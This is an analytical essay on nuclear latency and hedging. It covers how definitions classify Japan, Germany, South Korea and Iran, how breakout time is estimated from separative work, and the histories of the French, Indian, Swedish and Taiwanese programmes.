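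Zimmt (2026), in *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons*, writes that for decades Iran sought a threshold capability without building a weapon, believing that the capability would deter attack without the harmful consequences of a breakout. Israel and the United States still struck Iran in June 2025. Brewer argues that from 2023 to 2025 Iran arguably met all of Fuhrmann's conditions for this strategy to work: it could produce fissile material, the stakes for it were high, and its programme was not unambiguously meant to produce weapons.

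Yet two months before the strikes, Fuhrmann had written that some American and Israeli officials believed Iran was determined to build the bomb, and that this belief removed deterrence by proliferation and encouraged calls for preventive attack. Iran's failure to deter the strikes fits his theory if restraint means what adversaries believe about a programme, because Iran then had too little of it, but counts against the theory if restraint means the programme's actual purpose. According to Brewer, Iran's capability did seem at first to help discourage a stronger American response to attacks by its proxies.

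In the Texas National Security Review podcast *Iran's Nuclear Tightrope* (2026), Brewer said he was confident that no country would see Iran as a successful case of latent deterrence. That leaves open what governments will do instead. According to Zimmt, the strikes have strengthened calls inside Iran to reassess its nuclear doctrine.

### Four states and their labels

Japan's status depends on the definition used. Levite and Dalton estimate that it is probably months from a bomb, which would put it at the threshold if only means counted. But they also require intention, which Japan seems to lack because it has no evident plan to build a bomb. It doesn't fit their latency stage either, because that stage is more than two years from a weapon, so their scale has no place for a state that is close to a bomb but has no plan to build one.

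Other writers label Japan differently. Whitlark and Mehta call it arguably the most advanced latent state and describe its current aspirations as purely civilian, while Narang classes it as a hedger. Fuhrmann quotes a former Japanese defence minister, Satoshi Morimoto, who said that the country's latency has "very great defensive deterrent functions". Fuhrmann also reports that Joe Biden, as US vice-president, told the Chinese leader Xi Jinping that Japan could build nuclear weapons "virtually overnight". Morimoto's remark shows that at least one senior Japanese figure came to value the capability as a deterrent, though neither remark shows that Japan built its plants for military reasons. A government that kept the plants partly for deterrence would be hedging, whatever its predecessors intended.

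Germany enriches uranium through URENCO, a consortium with Britain and the Netherlands, so it counts as latent under Whitlark and Mehta's definition. Fuhrmann ranks it with the Netherlands as the NATO members best placed for latent deterrence, but Ford (2024), in *Nuclear “Latency” and its Discontents*, says Germany is not in any real way close to weaponisation. Fuhrmann focuses mainly on the ability to produce material, which he thinks can leave a state perhaps only a few months from a bomb. An enrichment plant doesn't help a state build the device itself, though, so Germany could be well placed to produce uranium and still be some way from a weapon.

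Germany's intentions also seem to have changed. According to Whitlark and Mehta, West Germany bargained hard with the United States during the Cold War, using its latent capacity to get more in return for giving up nuclear weapons. None of these writers describes Germany today as hedging.

Many South Korean politicians and some former officials call for "nuclear latency", openly meaning the capability to develop nuclear weapons. Song Min-soon, a former foreign minister, wants it so that the country can "go nuclear if necessary". This would be hedging under Levite and Dalton's definitions, in which latency is unintended. Fuhrmann notes that South Korea has done only laboratory-scale enrichment and reprocessing and currently cannot make enough material for a bomb. If it later acquired plants like Japan's, an inspector might find the same equipment in both countries, but South Korea would have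 a public record of people wanting that equipment for military reasons.

Iran before June 2025 is the best fit for Levite and Dalton's threshold category. It had several bombs' worth of near-weapon-grade uranium, for which they see no plausible, legitimate civil or commercial purpose. Brewer writes that by October 2023 it could have produced enough weapon-grade uranium for a first bomb within weeks. It had run a secret weapons programme until 2003 and reportedly tried to preserve parts of that work. In February 2024 Ali Akbar Salehi, a former head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, compared the country's capabilities to car parts and said Iran had made both the gearbox and the engine.

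Even so, American intelligence agencies judged until mid-2024 that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. They thought building a weapon would still require a political decision. Brewer's estimate of "weeks" therefore covers only the time needed to produce the fissile material, and a working device would have taken longer.

### What an observer can tell from capability

A definition of latency based only on nuclear plants and material puts Japan and Iran in the same category. Whitlark and Mehta accept this and describe the two as latent states with different aspirations. Adding intention to the definition separates them, but then examining plants and material is no longer enough to apply it, and Whitlark and Mehta think it is very hard, perhaps impossible, for outsiders to be certain what a state intends.

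Observers have other evidence of a state's intentions. Iran's past weapons programme and its production of 60 per cent enriched uranium without a convincing civilian use are good reasons to suspect its motives. Levite and Dalton recommend looking at this kind of context, including whether the scale of an activity suits its stated purpose. Such evidence is much weaker when a state has a plausible civilian reason for every plant, as in latent proliferation. It is also least reassuring when the state is close to a bomb, because a mistake about its intentions then leaves little time to respond.

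It would be clearer to judge how close a state is separately from what it seems to intend. Levite and Dalton's scale assumes that capability and intention increase together, but Japan has a great deal of capability and no evident plan, while South Korea's advocates of latency have a stated aim and lack the material. Placing either country at a single point on the scale would hide this mismatch, which is the most important fact about each case.

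### Ford's case for looking at the political setting

Christopher Ford, a former American non-proliferation official, calls latency a "slippery" concept. It is a continuum, so there is no clear point at which a country becomes latent. It is also widespread, because almost any reasonably sophisticated country could in theory build a bomb if it were determined to, and nobody can erase the knowledge of how.

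This is a good objection to treating latency as a property that some countries have and others lack. It resembles Roberta Wohlstetter's complaint that every country has the "option" of building a bomb. But one can still use critical time to compare countries along a continuum, and Ford himself says that how close a country is to a bomb matters a great deal.

He adds that the country also matters. He argues that governments worry about Iran and not Germany partly because Iran is closer to a weapon and partly because its government has destabilised the Middle East. He thinks Japan's latency may be useful if it helps deter Chinese aggression. He would prefer a latent Japan to one with no such capability or one with a bomb, but a Japanese bomb to Chinese domination of East Asia.

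The importance of latency also depends on the balance of power. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 60,000 nuclear weapons between them, so another country's ability to build a few made little difference. Each also had reasons and means to restrain its own allies. Ford argues that latency has become more important because the two arsenals have shrunk and alliances have loosened. A country's latency can therefore worry others more even if its nuclear facilities have not changed.

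Ford explains why governments react differently to similar capabilities, but he does not give them a standard they could agree on. A Chinese official would be unlikely to share his view of Japan. Levite and Dalton point out that the United States consented to Japan's enrichment and reprocessing programme in 1988 but has not given South Korea equivalent permission. They warn that case-by-case treatment will meet fierce resistance from states that think it favours one country's allies over its foes.

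Ford concludes that preventing proliferation now depends less on denying technology than on influencing political decisions, including the decision to come close to a bomb. Other governments can try to change the minds of leaders who are hedging. But if a state is getting closer through projects that its ministers regard as purely civilian, other governments would first have to persuade those ministers that they have a decision to make about weapons.

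## Measuring how close a programme is

When officials say a country is a week or a year from a bomb, they usually mean its breakout time, which is how long it would need to produce enough weapon-grade material for one weapon. Breakout time is only part of critical time, which ends with a working explosive. Analysts still rely on breakout time because they can calculate it from quantities inspectors measure.

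### What goes into a breakout estimate

The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) explains that the time a state needs to produce uranium for one weapon depends on its enrichment capacity and on the size and enrichment level of its starting stock. An analyst also has to choose how much weapon-grade uranium to count as enough, and whether to assume the state would use plants it has declared to the IAEA or hidden ones.

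Each of these inputs can change the answer a good deal. Iran Watch's *Iran Moves Closer to a Bomb* (2010) estimated that 2,952 of Iran's oldest centrifuges would need about eight months to enrich 1,200 kg of low-enriched uranium gas to 19.75 per cent if each machine performed poorly, but four if each performed twice as well. The number of machines alone is therefore a poor guide to how long enrichment would take, though the International Crisis Group complained that the US Congress gave it disproportionate attention.

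Analysts typically set the target at the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg of uranium-235, which is about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. Iran Watch assumed that about 22 kg of uranium-235 would be enough, which shortens the estimate by roughly an eighth.

If inspectors lose access, the calculation soon becomes impossible. The physicist John Holdren wrote in *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (May 2026) that nobody could say publicly how long Iran would now need. It was unclear how much of its 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent Iran could still reach, or how many centrifuges had survived the attacks on its plants.

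### How much of the work is already done

The standard measure of enrichment effort is separative work. An enrichment plant splits its feed into a product with more uranium-235 and a waste stream with less. If F, P and W are the masses of feed, product and waste, and x is the fraction of uranium-235 in each, then

F = P + W

F·x_F = P·x_P + W·x_W

and the separative work is

S = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)).

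V is called the value function. When masses are in kilograms, S is in separative work units. MIT's *Additional Note on Uranium Enrichment and Separative Work* (2001) explains that in an ideal plant S is proportional to the energy and capital required, so it also tracks cost.

Suppose a plant starts from natural uranium, at 0.711 per cent, and makes 1 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent, pausing at 3.67, 20 and 60 per cent. The first step leaves waste at 0.3 per cent. The later steps leave waste at the natural level, which the plant reuses as feed.

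The value function is 4.869 for natural uranium, 5.771 for the 0.3 per cent waste and 3.028 for the 3.67 per cent product. Each kilogram of that product requires 8.20 kg of feed and leaves 7.20 kg of waste, so the first step takes

S = 3.028 + (7.20 × 5.771) − (8.20 × 4.869) ≈ 4.66 units,

allowing for rounding. The plant needs 30.2 kg of this product to end up with 1 kg at 90 per cent, so the first step takes about 140 units in all. The same method gives the other rows.

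| Enrichment reached | Uranium needed at this level (kg) | Separative work in this step (units) | Share of all the work done so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.67% | 30.2 | 140.5 | 73% |
| 20% | 4.6 | 36.9 | 92% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 11.5 | 98% |
| 90% | 1.0 | 4.1 | 100% |

The first step of enrichment takes most of the work because the plant has to process so much material. The plant raises the share of uranium-235 by removing uranium-238, and it has removed nearly all of the original uranium-238 by the time the uranium reaches 20 per cent.

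The shares depend on how the plant handles its waste. If every step strips the waste down to 0.3 per cent, the total work is the same, but more of it falls in the later steps, and the shares become 64, 90 and 98 per cent. Holdren, who assumes 0.3 per cent waste and a 93 per cent product, finds that 71 per cent of the work is complete at 5 per cent enrichment and 97 per cent at 60 per cent.

Goldston (2026), in *Iran’s Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, estimates that 99 per cent of the work of enriching uranium to weapon grade is done by the time it reaches 60 per cent. His figure for the remaining work matches a calculation in which the final waste still contains 20 per cent uranium-235. Leaving that much uranium-235 in the waste roughly halves the work of the last step but yields about 14 per cent less weapon-grade uranium. The published figures differ mainly because of such choices,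 but in all of them most of the work is at the lower enrichment levels.

Power reactors use uranium enriched to low levels, and some research reactors and advanced designs use uranium enriched to close to 20 per cent. A state can therefore do about nine-tenths of the enrichment work for a bomb before it reaches levels that are hard to explain by civilian needs. This strongly supports the claim that civilian and military programmes share most of the steps towards bomb material.

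But the percentages apply only to the uranium a state has. One significant quantity requires about 840 kg of uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent, so a state with 84 kg has done 73 per cent of the enrichment work needed for a tenth of a bomb's material.

A civilian programme can easily enrich enough uranium for weapons. Holdren estimates that a large power reactor needs about 20,000 kg of uranium enriched to 5 per cent every year. The plant that enriches it could instead enrich enough uranium for some 15 to 30 weapons a year. Iran's plants before June 2025 were too small to fuel its one power reactor but had the theoretical capacity to enrich uranium for at least six weapons a year. A small enrichment plant is therefore harder to justify as an energy project than a large one, even though the large one could produce far more material for bombs.

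### From work to time

Dividing the remaining enrichment work by a plant's annual capacity gives a rough breakout time. A plant with a capacity of 5,000 separative work units a year would need about 13 months to produce one significant quantity from natural uranium, three and a half months from uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent, one month from 20 per cent and eight days from 60 per cent.

The size of the stock also matters. If the state had only half of the 840 kg it needed at 3.67 per cent, it would have to make up the difference from natural uranium, and the time would rise from three and a half months to about eight. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran therefore limited both centrifuges and stock. According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, these limits raised Iran's breakout time to more than a year.

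These are minimum times because they assume that the machines run without accidents or sabotage and that the operators lose no time adapting the plant. Levite and Dalton add that a state which has enriched uranium only on a pilot scale may find it difficult, costly and risky to expand production.

### Hidden plants

A state can also "sneak out" by moving to a weapon in secret. Gary Samore, writing as director of the Crown Center at Brandeis University, distinguishes this from breakout, in which Iran would enrich as fast as possible at its declared plants while trying to keep inspectors from noticing in time.

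Most published breakout times don't account for sneak-out, in which a state makes fissile material at secret plants. The Congressional Research Service notes that the one-year estimate for Iran assumed it would use declared plants, although the US government had judged that Iran was more likely to use covert ones. Neither the US government nor the IAEA has publicly described evidence that Iran is producing fissile material in secret. A Carnegie Endowment (2014) article argued for concentrating on hidden plants on the grounds that well-chosen inspections could make an attempt at sneak-out fail.

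A state may also combine the two routes. The Washington Institute describes a case in which Iran makes low-enriched uranium at a known plant and then takes it to a smaller, undeclared one. The second plant could be smaller because much of the separative work would already be done. It would have to do only about a quarter of the total work if it started with uranium at 3.67 per cent, and about a fiftieth if it started at 60 per cent. A legal stock of enriched uranium therefore shortens breakout time and makes an undeclared plant easier to hide.

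Levite and Dalton think that sneaking out would probably take longer than breaking out, but that the difference would be extremely difficult to estimate. For other governments, the more useful measure is the time between their discovery of the effort and the first bomb. A two-year secret programme that they discover in its last month gives them less warning than a six-month breakout that inspectors report in its first week.

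### What a breakout time leaves out

Breakout time covers only the production of fissile material for a weapon. American officials estimated separately how long the other steps in building one would take, and the Congressional Research Service gives both estimates for Iran. When the 2015 negotiations ended, US intelligence judged that Iran would need a year for those other steps. Iran could do them while it was enriching uranium, so with a breakout time of one year it would have needed about a year in total to build a weapon.

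In March 2022, a State Department official put Iran's breakout time at as little as one week. The following month, the department said weaponisation would still take about a year. If both figures were right, Iran's breakout time had fallen by a factor of about fifty while its critical time had hardly changed. A year later General Mark Milley, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Iran would need "several months" to produce a weapon, but did not explain his assumptions. Holdren cites respectable estimates that Iran would take between a month and a year to make weapons once it had the material.

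Breakout time still matters, because a state could finish much of the weapon design in secret and leave the enrichment until last. Breakout time would then be most of the time it still needed to get a bomb. The concept also helped to quantify American goals in the talks, a State Department official told the Congressional Research Service. That is a more modest purpose than predicting when Iran would have a bomb.

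Breakout time also leaves out delivery and military preparation. Levite and Dalton note that armed forces need, for example, command-and-control procedures, training, and ways to protect the weapons and prevent accidents. A state that is ahead on missiles but short of uranium may get a usable weapon sooner than one with plenty of uranium and no suitable missile, even though the first state's estimated breakout time would be longer.

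Governments also vary greatly in how well they organise this work. Sagan (2010), in *Nuclear Latency and Nuclear Proliferation*, gives several examples. In Egypt in the 1960s, President Nasser gave the nuclear weapons programme little money or priority, partly because an ally of his chief rival ran it. In Romania, the president's wife chose scientists largely by whether they would support her candidacy for a Nobel Prize. But bad government does not guarantee failure. After the 1991 Gulf War, investigators found that Iraq had been much closer to a weapon than the CIA had estimated, despite corruption and a culture of fear that encouraged officials to exaggerate their progress.

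### Sagan's critique of latency estimates

Sagan argues that many estimates of how many states could build a bomb measure the wrong things. For a 1984 study, Stephen Meyer had no direct data on which countries had enough nuclear engineers and specialists in explosives and electronics. He treated three years of running a research reactor as evidence that a country had the engineers. As evidence that it had the specialists, he accepted either car manufacturing or car assembly combined with radio and television manufacturing. By these and other indicators, 34 states had a latent capability in 1982.

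Richard Stoll later updated the data and found 48 such states in 1992, but he assumed that every state could buy uranium on the world market. A third study, by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, rated Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea in 2001, five years before the first North Korean test. It also rated Egypt above South Africa, which had already built six weapons and dismantled them.

Sagan says such studies confuse latency with self-sufficiency, which is whether a country could eventually build a bomb without outside help. General industrial capacity matters for self-sufficiency, but how soon a state could have a bomb depends much more on whether it can enrich uranium or separate plutonium.

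Sagan finds the technical studies better, but thinks they neglect politics. In 1977 Albert Wohlstetter's team estimated that nine countries with access to fissile material could each build a bomb within a year, that fifteen with reactors but no separated material would need four years, and that the rest would need at least six. The team based these times on American experience and so, according to Sagan, assumed that other governments would be as competent and determined as the United States had been and would face little opposition at home.

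A 2006 study by Robert Harney and colleagues listed 196 tasks in a uranium weapons programme. It estimated that making six weapons would take about six and a half years under normal conditions and five in a crash programme. Sagan thinks these estimates could be too low, because many states would be less competent than the study assumes, or too high, because a state in a hurry might skip much of the American testing for safety and reliability.

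The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, reviewed the history of centrifuge enrichment and found that 18 countries had taken an interest in it and seven had produced material, after 14 years on average. Sagan objects that such averages mix advanced countries with poor ones, and that later programmes have faced stricter export controls.

He concludes that a single general measure of latency is "likely to be a chimera". Even states with the same technology would take different amounts of time to build a weapon, because they differ in how urgently they want one and what kind they want. Outside observers often say that Japan could build a weapon in six months to a year. An internal Japanese government study reportedly estimated three to five years, but it assumed a miniaturised warhead for a missile, a new reactor and a larger reprocessing plant.

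Critical time depends on what leaders decide to build and how much they are willing to spend, which is a serious problem for treating it as a purely technical fact. Analysts can partly address this by stating which weapon and what level of effort they assume. Breakout time is less affected, because the separative work needed for a given amount of uranium is the same in every country.

### Bias inside and outside the programme

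Even well-informed experts acting in good faith may disagree about how close a state is to having a weapon. Levite and Dalton explain that scientists inside a programme know what they have achieved, but have usually never combined all the parts into a weapon. They may therefore underestimate how hard the remaining work is, and may not know about foreign efforts to sabotage the programme. They also have reasons to mislead their superiors. Iraqi scientists appear to have promised Saddam Hussein faster progress than was technically feasible.

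Foreign assessors usually come from established nuclear powers and judge a programme by their own countries' practices, which may be decades old and more cautious than the state being assessed would choose. They may therefore overestimate how long the programme needs. Assessors who know about sabotage may also overestimate its effect. Political leaders then use the estimates for their own purposes, and may exaggerate the danger or play it down.

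Insiders may expect a weapon too soon and foreigners too late, so their estimates can differ without either side being dishonest. Insiders who expect quick success may also persuade their leaders to go ahead with a programme that then takes much longer. Other governments that believed the insiders' promises would expect the weapon too early, but they would still have good reason to worry about the decision to build it.

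### Judging by activity instead

Observers can look for an action that suggests a state is close to having a weapon, such as preparing a nuclear test. In 1977, the Soviet Union and the United States discovered that South Africa was preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert, and both pressed it to stop. South Africa did not test, but it went on to build weapons in secret.

When South Africa's nuclear test site came to light, the country had not yet produced any highly enriched uranium. It was still some way from a bomb, though an analyst who looked only at the site might have thought one was imminent. The site was nevertheless the clearest sign of what South Africa was preparing to do, and an assessment based only on its uranium stock would have missed it.

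Like South Africa, Brazil prepared for nuclear tests. It dug two shafts, presumably to develop the ability to carry out what it called peaceful nuclear explosions, but never used them. It sealed the site in 1990 and did not acquire nuclear weapons, whereas South Africa secretly built an arsenal after its test preparations. Levite and Dalton conclude that such activities are not enough to show how close a state is to acquiring nuclear weapons.

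A test site is useful evidence that someone in authority has approved work towards an explosion. A stock of enriched uranium is much weaker evidence of approval, but a better guide to how soon the state could have the material for a bomb. Observers need both kinds of evidence, but a state that comes close to a bomb through civilian work alone has no reason to dig a test shaft, so other governments have to judge it mainly by its plants and material. Japan already has tonnes of separated plutonium, so estimating how soon it could obtain material adds little, and cannot settle whether a weapon is six months or five years away.

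## France, India, Sweden and Taiwan: where the decisions were taken

To tell whether anyone decided to bring a state close to a bomb, one has to know who approved each step and what they knew about weapons at the time. Measuring the state's plutonium cannot show this. France, India, Sweden and Taiwan all had civilian plants that could contribute to a bomb, and in all four somebody eventually approved work on the device itself. France and India exploded one, while Sweden and Taiwan stopped short. The order of events matters most, because a country that was already close to a bomb before anyone approved such work supports the claim that civilian progress alone can bring a state that close.

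### India's plutonium before 1964

In January 1947, seven months before independence, Jawaharlal Nehru told Indian scientists that the country could not neglect atomic energy just "because it might be used for war". *Ploughshares and Swords* (Sarkar 2022), a history based on archives in several countries, shows how India then acquired the means to produce plutonium. Canada supplied a research reactor, CIRUS, which ran on American heavy water and started up in 1960. An American firm provided designs for Phoenix, the reprocessing plant at Trombay, near Bombay. India finished Phoenix in February 1964 and began feeding it spent fuel that May, weeks before Nehru died.

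Officially, the separated plutonium was to fuel breeder reactors, the second stage of a long-term energy plan by Homi Bhabha, the physicist who ran the programme. India had no power reactors yet, so the plant's plutonium had to come from CIRUS.

Roberta Wohlstetter wrote, in the essay that Zarate and Sokolski reprint, that India decided to separate plutonium in 1956, long before it decided to make an explosive. Later writers are less sure that the early programme was innocent. Sarkar argues that its leaders wanted "freedom of action" and deliberately chose technologies that had both civilian and military uses. According to The Wire's *Homi Bhabha, Jawaharlal Nehru and the Bomb*, Nehru's statements from late 1955 showed that he understood the importance of a weapons option, while Bhabha quietly prepared for the day when India would need a bomb. But Abraham and Ramana point out that Nehru promised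 in 1957 that India would never use atomic energy for evil purposes, and they have little doubt that he would have counted a nuclear explosion among them.

Nehru may well have hated the bomb and still wanted India to be able to make one. If so, India was already hedging when it chose to separate plutonium, and Wohlstetter's main example of drift began with a deliberate choice.

The way India ran CIRUS also raises doubts. In 1964 the US State Department's intelligence bureau noted that India was changing the reactor's fuel every six months, unusually often for a reactor of that kind. Research and training could explain this, but short irradiation also produces the plutonium best suited to weapons. By mid-1964 India had replaced the Canadian fuel with its own, and Bhabha maintained that Canada's safeguards no longer applied to it. All this happened before China's first nuclear test in October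 1964, which is usually treated as the start of India's interest in a bomb. This suggests that somebody at Trombay wanted unsafeguarded, weapon-grade plutonium, but not that the prime minister had asked for it.

### What Shastri approved

Lal Bahadur Shastri, who succeeded Nehru, opposed building a bomb. On 4 October 1964, Bhabha said that India could make one within eighteen months of deciding to. China tested a nuclear device twelve days later, and on 24 October Bhabha said on the radio that fifty atomic bombs would cost less than 100 million rupees, or about $21 million. Members of Shastri's own party began to demand the bomb. He told them in early November that such talk had no place in the party's deliberations.

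On 27 November, parliament debated a motion in favour of manufacturing nuclear weapons. Shastri's government defeated it, but Shastri told members that Bhabha thought India should "augment the development of nuclear devices" for peaceful uses. The American Plowshare programme was then studying such uses, and a nuclear device for digging harbours differs little from a bomb. Sarkar notes that Shastri did not say whether such a programme would begin in India or had already begun. The *Times of India* reported the next day that he had held firm against the bomb.

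The CIA saw the explosives project as a political compromise. Opponents of the bomb could say that India's policy had not changed, and supporters could feel that they would not lose a year of weapons development.

Accounts differ on how Shastri gave his approval. According to Wohlstetter, Shastri privately permitted more than his public position allowed. Abraham and Ramana say that he "essentially" sanctioned work towards a peaceful explosion, while Nuclear Weapon Archive, a detailed website run by an enthusiast, treats the speech in parliament as the authorisation. The American Nuclear Museum, drawing on George Perkovich's history of the Indian bomb, quotes Shastri as saying that India's "present policy" was not to make a bomb, but that he did not know what might happen later.

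In all these accounts, Shastri refused to build a weapon but allowed work that would make one easier to build. Allowing that work was a decision to shorten India's critical time, even if he described it as engineering research. He made the decision after a public argument about the bomb, so he almost certainly knew what it meant.

### Eighteen months, six months, or five years

American officials thought India needed much longer than the eighteen months, and later six months, that Wohlstetter quoted. A White House staff memo of June 1963 put the earliest Indian explosion in 1967 or 1968. A State Department planning paper that October estimated that if India decided to build a device in 1964, it could explode one by 1969 or 1970.

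The reprocessing plant's performance supports the longer estimates. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, Phoenix ran at a fraction of its planned capacity and had an explosion in its first months. India did not have enough plutonium for one device until about 1969. If that is right, India could not have made a bomb in eighteen months in 1964, or in six months in 1966, however good the design.

The final stage of the programme also makes it hard to believe that India could have built and exploded a device within six months in 1966. According to Atomic Archive's *The Peaceful Explosion*, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi authorised work on the device on 7 September 1972. India exploded it on 18 May 1974, just over twenty months later. The team of about 75 may not have hurried, but it started from a much better position than India was in in 1966. By 1972 India had the plutonium, and its scientists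 had been working on the physics of the device for several years.

The published figures were therefore poor measurements of critical time. Bhabha wanted a bomb programme, so he had a reason to make it sound quick and cheap. India's critical time fell, but it probably did not become short until about five years after Shastri gave his permission.

Wohlstetter's argument that civilian spending makes a weapon easier to choose is better supported. In 1966 a panel advising Lord Chalfont, a British foreign office minister, concluded that India had almost everything it needed for low-yield warheads. The panel estimated that a single test would cost about £1 million, which was negligible compared with what India had already spent on its nuclear programme. Bhabha's own estimate had been £3 million to £6 million.

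### From Shastri's death to the 1974 test

Shastri and Bhabha died within two weeks of each other in January 1966. Wohlstetter wrote that the debate after China's test led "more or less steadily" to India's own explosion, but later accounts describe a programme that stopped and started. *Nuclear Programs and Policies* says that India had nearly all the infrastructure it needed to produce nuclear weapons by the time Bhabha died, but Nehru's successors refused to let the scientists build them. Vikram Sarabhai, who took over from Bhabha, told visiting American scientists in June 1966 that national policy was "at present" against developing nuclear weapons. He added that India could not sign away its right to defend itself.

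Work on the device resumed in 1967 or 1968 at the Trombay research centre. Raja Ramanna, who led it, recruited Rajagopala Chidambaram to study how plutonium's density changes under pressure, which a designer must know to make an implosion bomb. When Sarabhai found out, he did not stop the work.

Historians disagree about who authorised this restart. According to Nuclear Weapon Archive, Perkovich thinks the scientists acted on their own initiative, while the Indian journalist Raj Chengappa reports that Indira Gandhi approved it. If Perkovich is right, India came closer to a bomb for a year or more without any decision by its political leaders. But the scientists themselves had decided to make one, so this was not civilian work that happened to have military uses. Ramanna recalled that he and his colleagues never discussed whether to make the bomb, only how (Chengappa, cited in Nuclear Weapon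 Archive 2001).

Accounts of India's 1974 test also conflict. According to *Nuclear Weapons*, a review of Perkovich's book in Issues in Science and Technology, Perkovich believes that India had found a satisfactory compromise in being able to build weapons without producing them, and that Gandhi's authorisation of the explosion was an aberration. In Wohlstetter's account, the programme had been heading towards the test for ten years. A commentator quoted in Frontline's *Pokhran* says that leading scientists persuaded Gandhi to approve it.

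*Perceptions and purpose of the bomb* (2021), which uses newly declassified documents, questions the common assumption that China's nuclear weapons drove India to seek its own, and tries to explain India's restraint. India's military chiefs were not pressing for a bomb. According to the Wilson Center's *Hawks and Doves*, a defence ministry note of August 1965 described China's bomb as a long-term threat but concentrated on conventional arms and the border with Pakistan.

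China's test, which came just before Shastri gave his permission, was too major to be the kind of minor event that Wohlstetter thought could affect the timing. The railway strike she mentioned took place in May 1974, but Gandhi had authorised the device twenty months earlier, so the strike could have influenced only the date of the explosion.

### France's late order and earlier commitments

General de Gaulle's government created France's atomic energy commission in October 1945. Until the early 1950s the commission's leaders alone controlled the nuclear programme, according to *Political Designs*, a study of French reactors. Governments were short-lived, and engineers and managers built their own political aims into their reactor designs. Pierre Guillaumat, who became the commission's administrator in 1951, was among those who thought the military programme should take priority, according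 to CVCE, a research centre on European integration.

In 1952 the politician Félix Gaillard presented the first five-year plan for atomic energy, which committed France to producing plutonium. Goldschmidt, who was a chemist at the commission, recalls in *France* that the Communist Party proposed an amendment to guarantee that nobody would ever use this plutonium for bombs. The National Assembly voted the amendment down, refusing to rule out a weapon although it had not decided to build one.

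France built three graphite reactors at Marcoule, in the south. According to Theatrum Belli's *5 février 1956*, the first, G1, started up in 1956 and could produce 10 kg of plutonium a year, slightly more than one significant quantity. Guillaumat had fought a proposed European defence treaty that would have limited France to 500 grams a year, so that producing a significant quantity would have taken sixteen years. He also opposed a plan for Euratom, the European atomic energy community, that would have required the other members' consent to a French bomb. An official who cared only about electricity would have had much less reason to object to either proposal.

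The commission's chronology, CEA (2025), records that in 1954 Prime Minister Pierre Mendès France launched a decision-making process "in favour of" nuclear armament. The process included creating the Bureau d'Études Générales (office of general studies), whose bland name concealed its work on weapons. The phrase "in favour of" is odd for a decision-making process, because it implies that the conclusion had already been at least partly reached.

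The next prime minister, Edgar Faure, instead announced in April 1955 that his government had decided to eliminate research into military uses of atomic power, according to *France Not To Make A-Bomb Or H-Bomb*, a news report in Papers Past. Yet the work continued, and on 30 November 1956, just after the Suez crisis, the armed forces ministry and the atomic energy commission signed a memorandum committing them to arrange a weapon test, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive. Either Faure was misleading the public, or officials continued a programme he had disowned.

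On 11 April 1958 Gaillard, by then prime minister, signed the formal order to make and test a device. *The Major Decisions That Led to the French Nuclear Tests* places his decision in principle at the beginning of that year. In July, after de Gaulle had returned to power, the government set the test for the first quarter of 1960. France exploded the device in the Sahara on 13 February 1960, 22 months after Gaillard's order.

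The classic account is Lawrence Scheinman's *Atomic Energy Policy in France Under the Fourth Republic* (1965). Driggs (1966), in *Book Reviews*, concludes from it that Gaillard's decision was already implicit in earlier programmes. On this reading, the formal order confirmed what France was already doing, but that is weaker support for the idea of drift than it seems, because some of those programmes were themselves military. By April 1958 France had been working on weapons for over three years, and two parts of the state had already agreed to hold a test.

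Writers also disagree about how far elected leaders were in control. The history Feiveson used gave the leading role to a small group of officials. *The technological priorities of French nuclear power*, in Reflets de la physique, attributes military nuclear development between 1950 and 1958 to the leaders of the Fourth Republic, and rejects the older image of the bomb as de Gaulle's project. The commission's chronology also gives politicians the leading role, though the commission has an interest in showing that ministers authorised what it did. Both versions can be partly true if officials prepared each step and a prime minister occasionally approved one.

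### Sweden's research into protection

Sweden's defence research institute began to study atomic weapons soon after Hiroshima. From 1947 a separate, majority state-owned company, AB Atomenergi, developed civilian reactors that used natural uranium and heavy water. Such reactors suited a country with its own uranium and no enrichment plant, and they were also well suited to producing plutonium.

In 1958 the institute asked for money to design a nuclear weapon. The government refused and paid for research into protection against nuclear attack instead. The governing Social Democrats were divided over the bomb and avoided a split by postponing the choice. They called this policy freedom of action, the same phrase Sarkar uses for what India's leaders wanted.

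To protect a population from a weapon, researchers need to know something about what it does, but it is much less obvious that they need to know how to build one. Sweden's programme nevertheless went as far as the implosion tests that Taylor described. In 1985 a Swedish technical magazine reported that weapons research had continued until 1972 under the heading of protection. Two years later a government inquiry concluded that the institute had not broken its instructions. The disagreement is mainly about how much the word "protection" could reasonably cover. Its vagueness was useful to a government that wanted to keep the option of building a weapon without saying so.

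Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and ratified it in 1970, having never built a full-scale plant to separate plutonium. Its defence scientists had learned a good deal about how a nuclear device works while its plutonium stayed in spent fuel, which is close to the reverse of the usual picture of latent proliferation.

### Taiwan's deliberate near-capability

In his foreword to Levite and Dalton's essay, Morell lists Taiwan among the possible threshold states that the United States had to deal with long before Iran. Taiwan's government began a secret nuclear weapons effort in the 1960s, after China's first test. A military research institute ran it alongside a nominally civilian nuclear energy institute. In 1973 Taiwan started up a research reactor that Canada had supplied, similar to India's CIRUS.

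Taiwan had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its reactor was under safeguards, and its leaders depended on American protection, which an open bomb programme would have put at risk. Participants later said the aim was to be able to produce a weapon within about three to six months of an order. This matches Levite and Dalton's definition of the threshold. Chiang Ching-kuo, who led the government from 1972, said publicly that Taiwan could make nuclear weapons but would not.

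The United States made Taiwan give up its reprocessing work in the late 1970s, but some of the weapons research continued. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a deputy director of the nuclear energy institute who had been passing information to the CIA, left for the United States. Washington then made Taiwan shut the reactor down.

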